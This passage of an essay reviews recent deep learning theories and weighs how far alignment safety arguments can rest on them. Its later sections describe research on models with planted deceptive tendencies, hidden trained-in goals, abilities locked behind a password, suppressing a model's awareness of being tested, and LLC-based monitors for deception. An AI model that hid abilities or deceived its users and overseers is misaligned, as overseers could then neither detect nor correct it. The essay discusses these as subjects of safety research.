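3. Theorists apply a limit outside its range, as when they used the infinite-width kernel to describe networks far narrower than their training sets are large.
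4. A principle gets credit for a model that researchers added to it, as active inference did for AXIOM's built-in knowledge of objects.
5. Nobody runs a simple baseline. Researchers had tracked the LLC for years before Ji and colleagues found that plain curvature ranks the components of Pythia-1B almost identically.
6. The theory can absorb any outcome, as when a free energy fits chemical spots that contain no beliefs.

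A sign of overreach is a reason to check a theory, but it doesn't refute the theory. When a result may depend on how it was measured, researchers can check it by measuring another way. A recent debate about vision and language models shows how much can change when they do.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it likened to Plato's ideal forms. Its most striking evidence was that as vision and language models get larger, they agree more on which items are alike, even though one kind works with images and the other with text.

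The comparison used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Each item has two lists, the ten images that the vision model places closest to it and the ten captions that the language model places closest. If the lists have three items in common, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

The theoretical argument depends on a strong assumption. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it treats every sensor as a one-to-one view of the underlying events, so that an image and its caption would each determine what happened. But the caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of different photographs.

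Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found problems with the measurements as well. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It equals 1 when two models agree on all of them up to scale, but it isn't zero for unrelated models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average value when the captions are randomly shuffled:

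√(*d*₁*d*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of items and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which each varies substantially. With 1,024 items, two representations of effective dimension 50 score 0.05 by chance, and two of dimension 300 score 0.29. Larger models can therefore look more alike just because their representations have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from.

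Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items many times and finding the best score each time. They then counted only the part of the real score above a high percentile of the shuffled scores. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability across 204 pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They named this narrower claim after Aristotle and describe it as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

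The correction also affects the result. Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between language model size and the best CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance score, even if the models agree best at other layers. In three of these families, that chance score grew at least as fast as the real one. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, using the original preprocessing, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore leave open whether the overall geometry converges. Some of these trends rest on only three model sizes.

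The evidence from the neighbour measure survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues, but it too depends on preprocessing. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, leaving out a step that clips extreme values changed the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had varied two things at once, because their global measure used distances and their local one did not. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap grew with capability even after the correction, but weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues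 found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global agreement beyond what comparing nearest neighbours already gave.

The number of items mattered more. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the ten-neighbour measure but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest item may not be close, so two models can agree simply because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make.

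This fall is partly due to scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million are a much finer test than ten out of 1,024. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1% of items. But vision and language models also differ in fine detail, which scale doesn't explain. Shi and colleagues increased a collection of images from 256 to 16,384. By the median rates they report, two Pythia models trained from different random starts kept about 96% of their overlap, pairs of vision models kept 42%, and vision–language pairs kept 9%. Unrelated models would keep 1.6%.

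Vision and language models still share coarse categories far more than expected by chance. In the original set-up, stronger language models also share more neighbours with vision models, although Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levels off among recent models. This regularity is interesting, but it is much weaker than convergence on a single representation.

The word "reality" makes the claim even stronger. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions rules out chance agreement, but it can't show whether the models have learned the structure of the world or only the distinctions people make when they take and describe photographs.

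### Litman's signal channel and reservoir

Elon Litman published the essay *A Theory of Deep Learning* in May 2026. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) contains the mathematics. It uses the neural tangent kernel of a finite network and lets the kernel change during training, so the theory also covers networks that learn features.

A model with one weight, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, shows the main idea. Suppose the training set contains the input 1 twice, labeled 1 once and 3 once. Training settles at *w* = 2. Removing the remaining errors would require one output to fall and the other to rise, but any change in *w* moves both outputs together. The errors stay in the training loss but have no effect on predictions for new inputs.

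Litman and Guo divide the combinations of a network's outputs into the *signal channel*, which training can change, and the *reservoir*, which it never changes. They prove that error in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. A Hacker News commenter objected that this is close to circular if the reservoir is defined as whatever doesn't affect the test. The paper avoids this by defining the reservoir only in terms of training. But the commenter also asked why SGD would put noise in the reservoir and signal in the channel, which the theorem doesn't explain.

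It also covers less than Litman and Guo suggest. They say it explains benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalises. In their account, the noise is trapped in the reservoir. But with squared error, training never reduces the error in the reservoir, so a network that has fitted every noisy label must have put all the noise into the signal channel. Explaining why this is harmless would require showing that the fitted noise hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

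Another theorem concerns noise inside the channel. Signal pushes the weights the same way in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time, while the random differences between batches add up only as the square root of training time. Training 100 times as long multiplies the signal's effect by 100 and the noise by 10. The bound also has a memorisation term that grows with training time but shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound assumes that replacing individual examples changes the gradients very little.

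If the loss is quadratic, a third result exactly links changes in training outputs to changes in test outputs. In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and the calculated test changes still had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones. But the calculation uses the kernel along the whole training path, including its values between training and test inputs, so it describes a finished run rather than forecasting a new one. Language models normally use cross-entropy loss, for which the exact result doesn't hold.

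The theory's most testable product is a training rule. For each weight, it compares the average gradient μ in a batch of *b* examples with the variance σ² between examples, and updates the weight only if

μ² > σ² / (*b* − 1).

A small transformer learning modular division reached 95% accuracy on new examples after 5,950 steps with this rule, and after 29,450 steps with AdamW, a standard training method. The rule also raised a small language model's final accuracy at predicting preferences from 0.566 to 0.641 when 30% of the preference labels were deliberately swapped.

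This theory gives practitioners a "knob" to turn, which one Hacker News reader complained that unifying theories never do. Still, ignoring gradients that are mostly noise makes sense even without the theory. A comparison with simpler noise filters, such as larger batches, would show how much the exact threshold contributes. To test the theory's account of generalisation, researchers could take two networks that fit the same noisy labels, measure their kernels early in training, and predict which will do better on new data.

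*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026), by other researchers, extends the theorem to other ways of evaluating a network and studies how the signal channel changes over time.

### Liu Ziyin's symmetry and noise

*Liu Ziyin's Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) combines results from about seven years of papers by MIT researcher Liu Ziyin and colleagues into a single programme. Its cover names OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Pro as the author, so the claim of unity may come more from the model than from Liu.

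The central claim is that symmetry, noisy finite steps and regularisation together determine which solution training finds. A symmetry here is a change in the weights that leaves the loss unchanged, as in the network *uvx*, where only the product of the weights matters. The loss can't favour one of these equivalent settings, but SGD can. If *e* is the output error on a batch times the input, one step with learning rate η changes *u* by −η*ev* and *v* by −η*eu*. A short calculation gives

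new (*u*² − *v*²) = (1 − η²*e*²) × old (*u*² − *v*²).

When η*e* is 0.1, each step reduces the imbalance between the weights by 1%. The weights approach equal size as long as noise keeps the error from vanishing. With infinitely small steps, the imbalance would never change.

The mechanism is real, and it leads to risky predictions. Halving the learning rate should make the imbalance shrink about a quarter as fast per step, for errors of the same size. Weight decay also evens out the weights, so a fair test has to leave it out. Another paper in the programme finds that, in an exactly solvable model, SGD tends towards solutions where gradients vary little between examples. These solutions can be sharp if the label noise is uneven, which contradicts the popular belief that SGD tends towards flat minima.

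The unified version is much harder to test. Its list of possible outcomes includes balance, sparsity, low rank, collapse, aligned representations and compression. One hypothesis predicts that representations, weights and gradients align during training, and a companion hypothesis predicts power laws between them when alignment fails. The equation for "entropic forces", which the overview describes as a template, adds unspecified corrections to the loss. Unless a theorist states beforehand which outcome a given network will reach, almost any result would fit the theory.

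Whether networks learn the same representation can depend on the conditions. Liu and Isaac Chuang proved a "perfect" Platonic hypothesis for one kind of deep linear network, showing that networks of different width and depth learn the same representation up to rotation. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances at any finite sample size they tried. With weight decay and enough data, the runs agreed reliably. These results don't contradict each other, but neither justifies a claim about networks in general.

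The overview acknowledges these gaps, calling the broadest claims plausible but incomplete and listing twelve open problems, each with a criterion for progress. One is to connect the solutions that training selects to performance on new data, so the programme does not yet explain generalisation. Another, which would be a good test of the whole programme, is to measure the noise and curvature in a transformer block and predict how its weights will drift in directions that leave the loss unchanged.

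### Entropy space

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Entropy Space Theory*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical foundation for all deep learning models. They start from the sound observation that a unit divides its possible inputs into groups, with every input in a group giving the same output. Their "entropy space" contains every possible way to divide the inputs. The six faces of a die, for example, can be divided in 203 ways, one of which separates low numbers from high. They measure each division by the logarithm of its number of groups and define a network's depth by how much this value falls.

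Li and colleagues' main theorem states that entropy space is a normed space, meaning a vector space with a consistent measure of length. In a vector space, every element needs an inverse that cancels it when the two are added. The proof fails because they define addition as the union of sets, and no set added to {1, 2} gives the empty set. They show only that subtracting a set from itself leaves nothing, which is a different operation. The rules for multiplication fail as well. Multiplying {1, 2} by 2 should give the same result as adding it to itself, but the first gives {2, 4} and the second gives {1, 2}.

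Li and colleagues' measure of distance, the number of groups on which two divisions differ, does work for finite sets. But repairing the algebra wouldn't by itself make the theory informative. They count it as an advantage that the space doesn't depend on a network's parameters and covers every possible model. For the same reason, the space is identical for a trained network, an untrained one and one that has memorised random labels. The paper reports no experiments. Its measure of depth could become testable if someone calculated it for trained networks, used it to predict which of them generalise, and compared those predictions with ones based on a simple count of layers or parameters.

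### The case against suspicion

A principle that makes no predictions of its own can still guide good research. Work on the free energy principle led Millidge to a simpler local learning rule. The Platonic hypothesis prompted better ways to compare networks, and it still suggests new experiments. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies it to models that learn to predict an environment and reports some convergence, though architecture limits it. Researchers can reasonably use such an idea to choose what to study next without believing it.

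Early theories often lack predictions, and engineering often comes before theory. Simon and colleagues note that steam engines motivated thermodynamics, and that aeroplanes built largely by trial and error motivated aerodynamics. Demanding precise predictions from the start might have discouraged both sciences. But Simon and colleagues also stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and activation in a neural network and repeat experiments easily. Because experiments are this easy, supporters of a young theory should be able to name a test of it, even if they can be excused for not having run one yet.

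Publicity is a poor guide to whether the mathematics is correct. The 2017 headline in Quanta Magazine overstated the article beneath it, but the 1999 theorem is correct. Litman's title also claims far more than the paper proves, but the theorem about the reservoir holds. The error in entropy space is in the proof, and a reader could find it only by checking the definition of addition.

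## How much an alignment argument can rest on such a theory

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including in situations their training did not cover. Researchers could use a theory of learning for three kinds of decision, each needing different evidence. They might fund or join a research programme based on the theory, which can make sense even if the programme will probably fail. They might adopt one of the theory's measurements as a tool, which requires evidence that it works better than simpler tools. Or they might use the theory to argue that a particular system is safe. Every step of that argument has to hold, because a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

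A funder can support researchers who use singular learning theory without believing the theory is right, if success would be valuable enough and failure would be informative. In 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded a grant to Resolution, a new organisation founded by researchers, including Murfet and Hoogland, from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is guaranteed, that $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and that the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution plans a portfolio of projects "all of which could fail", in the hope that any success would give people more confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. It says it would also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result.

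### The case for theory

Proponents often compare AI to the steam engine. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes a boiler explosion at Norwich that killed ten people in 1817. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Decades later, thermodynamics explained why the engines behaved as they did. Hoogland compares today's AI guardrails to the safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests, and argues that these measures will not be enough as AI grows more powerful.

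The history also supports a more practical approach. Hoogland credits later theory with explaining when mechanical systems suddenly break, but the committee's safety measures came before that theory. The comparison would be stronger with an example of a disaster that theory prevented and testing alone would not have.

Hoogland argues, more specifically, that two models can behave identically in training but differently in use, so their behaviour in training can't show which one is safe. The difference lies in their internal structure, which the training data largely determine. Most alignment methods are ordinary training methods applied to different data, so a theory that linked data to structure could help developers choose the right data.

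In the AXRP interview, Murfet adds a reason to worry about current methods. Patterns that explain many observations, such as arithmetic, may become embedded more deeply in a model than the good behaviour that safety training adds. If conditions then changed, the model might keep its abilities but lose its good behaviour. Murfet hopes that singular learning theory will eventually measure which structures are fragile, but calls this a motivating story and "not one that has a lot of support right now".

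Researchers also hope to detect new structure during training. The stages that small language models go through are mostly not visible in the loss curve, so a measure such as the LLC might reveal a new ability before it appears in the model's behaviour. Timaeus, reviewing its work in 2024, said it had verified key predictions of the theory and scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters. But an estimator can run on a large model without giving a reliable estimate, as Ji and colleagues found with Pythia-1B.

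In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about such warnings. They judge the evidence for the LLC largely retrospective, because nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. They find the same weakness in nearly all proposed internal warning signs, whatever theory they come from.

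An LLC-based alarm would also have to compete with simpler forecasts. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much earlier the ability to do it appears. From this, they could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes a research group that uses statistical physics to explain what happens inside neural networks. Its members argue that methods fitted to today's models may fail on future ones, while methods based on general principles of learning have a better chance of carrying over. One team, led by Vaintrob, develops theory, another builds tools, and a third creates artificial datasets with a known structure so that researchers can check whether a tool finds it.

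In early results from the group's progress report, PIRAMID measured the neural tangent kernel of networks that had learned modular addition and found that its main directions matched the features in the known solution. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. The match improved fastest near the start of grokking. Researchers already knew how these networks work, so the results test the method but do not yet show that it can give early warning.

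PIRAMID's most practical results come from a method that searches for small weight changes with large effects on behaviour. With fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85% of the performance that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model otherwise showed only when given a password. The method could help auditors find hidden abilities in models. However, PIRAMID describes it as a heuristic, so its success is only weak evidence that the underlying physics is right.

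A guarantee for a whole system would require more. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes using renormalisation, a technique physicists use to describe a system at successively larger scales, to bound how much the details left out of an explanation could affect the model. A safety argument could use such a bound, but the paper sets out a research agenda and does not yet provide a guarantee.

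### The case for simpler models

*Quick Paper Review* argues that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activity has dimensions. The toy models led to sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. At least one leading AI company uses variants of these autoencoders in production.

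*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* agrees that existing theory is in poor shape but concludes instead that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. So far, the reviewer has better evidence of practical use. But a tool can be useful without fully explaining a model. Barez and colleagues list several problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that duplicate one another or change between training runs.

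This dispute is partly about which decision matters most. Barez and colleagues contrast "pragmatic" researchers, who use whatever helps with a concrete safety problem, with "ambitious" ones, who want to understand a model's computations completely. In one pragmatic study, researchers found a direction in the activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, which let them examine its behaviour more reliably without explaining the whole mechanism. An ambitious researcher can accept this result and still object that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden danger elsewhere in the model.

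### Patterning

Hoogland's hope of controlling a model's structure through its data has already had a direct test. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used *susceptibilities*, which measure how a network would respond if a particular token counted for slightly more in training. To estimate one, they vary the weights of one attention head around their trained values, using the same kind of noisy sampling as for the LLC. For each draw they record φ, the rise in the average loss, and ℓ − L, the token's loss minus the average loss. The susceptibility is

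χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose there are only two draws, equally likely. In one, φ is 0.1 and ℓ − L is 0. In the other, φ is 0.3 and ℓ − L is 0.4. The covariance is 0.02, so χ = −0.02. Now move 1% of the total training weight to this token. Draws with a high loss on the token become less likely. At τ = 30, the value Wang and Murfet used for their language model, the average of φ falls from 0.200 to 0.194. The susceptibility predicts this fall from the original draws alone: 30 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.006.

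Repeating the calculation for many heads and tokens gives a matrix. Linear algebra splits it into pairs, each linking a pattern of tokens to a pattern of heads. To change a pattern of heads, Wang and Murfet change the training weight of the matching tokens. A link a tenth as strong needs a change ten times as large for the same effect. Weak links are hard to use because the method assumes very small changes.

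Wang and Murfet tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. One of the pairs linked repeated phrases to the *induction circuit*, a group of heads that continue such phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier, these heads help the model predict "cat" after a later "the". Wang and Murfet multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models at each setting.

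At a weight of 0, the induction heads hardly formed. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained at 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two at the normal weight. But the steering also changed how the models trained at 0 responded to numbers and parts of words, and all the altered settings gave a higher loss on the original data.

The only baseline was training with the normal weights. This comparison shows that the chosen tokens matter, but not that susceptibilities are needed to find them. A short program could search a text for repeated phrases, and a model unsurprisingly learns less about continuing them when they no longer count in training. Such a search would also take far less computation than calculating the susceptibilities, which took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for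 larger models.

### Steering between two rules

In a harder test, the networks had to decide whether strings of up to 40 brackets were correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out every wrongly nested string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could score perfectly on that data either by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket. Testing a network on the excluded strings revealed which rule it had learned, because only a network that counted would accept them.

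Since the posterior should favour the lower LLC when two rules fit equally well, Wang and Murfet set out to raise the unwanted rule's LLC by changing the data. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 strings, looking for those that affected the two kinds of network most differently, and found two types:

- *Almost nested* strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end.
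- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are usually ahead in the running count.

They generated thousands more strings of each type, replaced some of the ordinary incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. The last column of the table gives average accuracy on the excluded strings, where 1 means that every network checks nesting and 0 means that every network counts.

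| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | rises for nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | rises for counting | fell for both, mostly for nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, even though the two rules give the same answers on all the added strings. This is good evidence that the measurements found influential examples. But the method was much better at producing the counting rule than the nesting rule. Developers who wanted the nesting rule would have raised average accuracy only to about one half.

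One of the two LLC predictions also failed. Wang and Murfet suggest, plausibly, that their changes were too large for an approximation that assumes tiny ones, since the almost equal strings made up more than a third of the new data. The prediction may also have failed because a susceptibility keeps φ fixed at the original loss, while they measured the new LLCs with the loss on the new data.

The experiment again lacked a comparison with simpler ways to choose strings, such as taking the ones that were hardest for the networks. It also required networks that had already learned each rule, as well as the excluded strings needed to tell those networks apart, and a developer worried about a hidden trait may have neither.

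Susceptibilities seem to detect more than these two examples. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses them to find hundreds of patterns in Pythia-14M, and Wang and Murfet report that half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in a larger Pythia model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the approach to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework does not address whether a response is reproducible. Susceptibilities come from sampling around one set of weights, so they can't show how much the response would vary if training continued. Wang and Murfet partly fill this gap by retraining networks in the two cases they tested.

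Even with a reliable way to steer training, developers would still have to decide what behaviour to aim for. Resolution's founders say that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when and how to intervene in training, but not the choice of behaviour.

### A safety argument as a chain

Suppose a developer argues that a new model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users, because an LLC-based monitor raised no alarm during training. This argument depends on four claims. The table gives each an illustrative probability, assuming the claims above it are true. The last column shows how probable it would be that all four claims are true if that row's claim became certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

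| Claim | Probability | Whole chain if certain |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem applies to this network | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| The estimator is accurate | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| The LLC tracks the tendency to deceive | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| The result holds at larger scale | 0.6 | 0.27 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.16. This is the probability that the argument works, not that the model is safe, because the model could be harmless for reasons the argument doesn't mention. The numbers are invented, but any long argument becomes less probable with each uncertain claim it depends on. If four claims were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 0.97 for the whole argument to reach 0.9.

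The most useful experiment would test whether the LLC tracks deception. Researchers could train many pairs of models that differ only in whether they have a planted tendency to deceive, and fix the alarm threshold in advance. A separate team, not told which models were deceptive, would then use the monitor to identify them. Barez and colleagues describe a similar exercise, in which teams of auditors had to find a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The test should also include simpler detectors, such as plain curvature. If the probability that the LLC tracks deception is 0.5, a conclusive result is equally likely to double the chain's probability to 0.32 or reduce it to zero.

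A direct test like this can also make Watanabe's theorem unnecessary, because an alarm that reliably picks out the deceptive models works as a detector whether or not the theorem applies to them. The estimator no longer has to be accurate either, since its output can track deception without equaling the true λ. Dropping only the claim about the theorem would barely help, because 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.18. Dropping both the theorem and the estimator's accuracy leaves only two claims, that the detector works in the tests and that it will work on a larger model with a tendency nobody planted. If a successful test raised the probability of the first to 0.9 and the second stayed at 0.6, the product would be 0.54.

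The bracket experiment shows that testing a tool is different from testing the explanation for it. Retraining the networks with more almost-equal strings did not raise the LLC as predicted, but it still moved them in the intended direction. A developer could use that result without accepting the theory's explanation of it.

The claim that a detector will work beyond its tests is the hardest to check directly, and a good theory could help most there. A planted tendency may differ from one that arises naturally, and nobody can test a detector on a model that doesn't exist yet. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled settings will continue in situations people can't easily control. The theory of wide networks has done something comparable for learning rates, but nobody has done it for a measure of deception.

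A probability of 16% is far too low to justify releasing a potentially dangerous model, but it could be high enough to justify a grant. Five independent research programmes, each with a 16% chance of success, would have about a 58% chance of at least one success. That chance falls if the programmes share a doubtful assumption, such as that SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling, because they would then tend to fail together.
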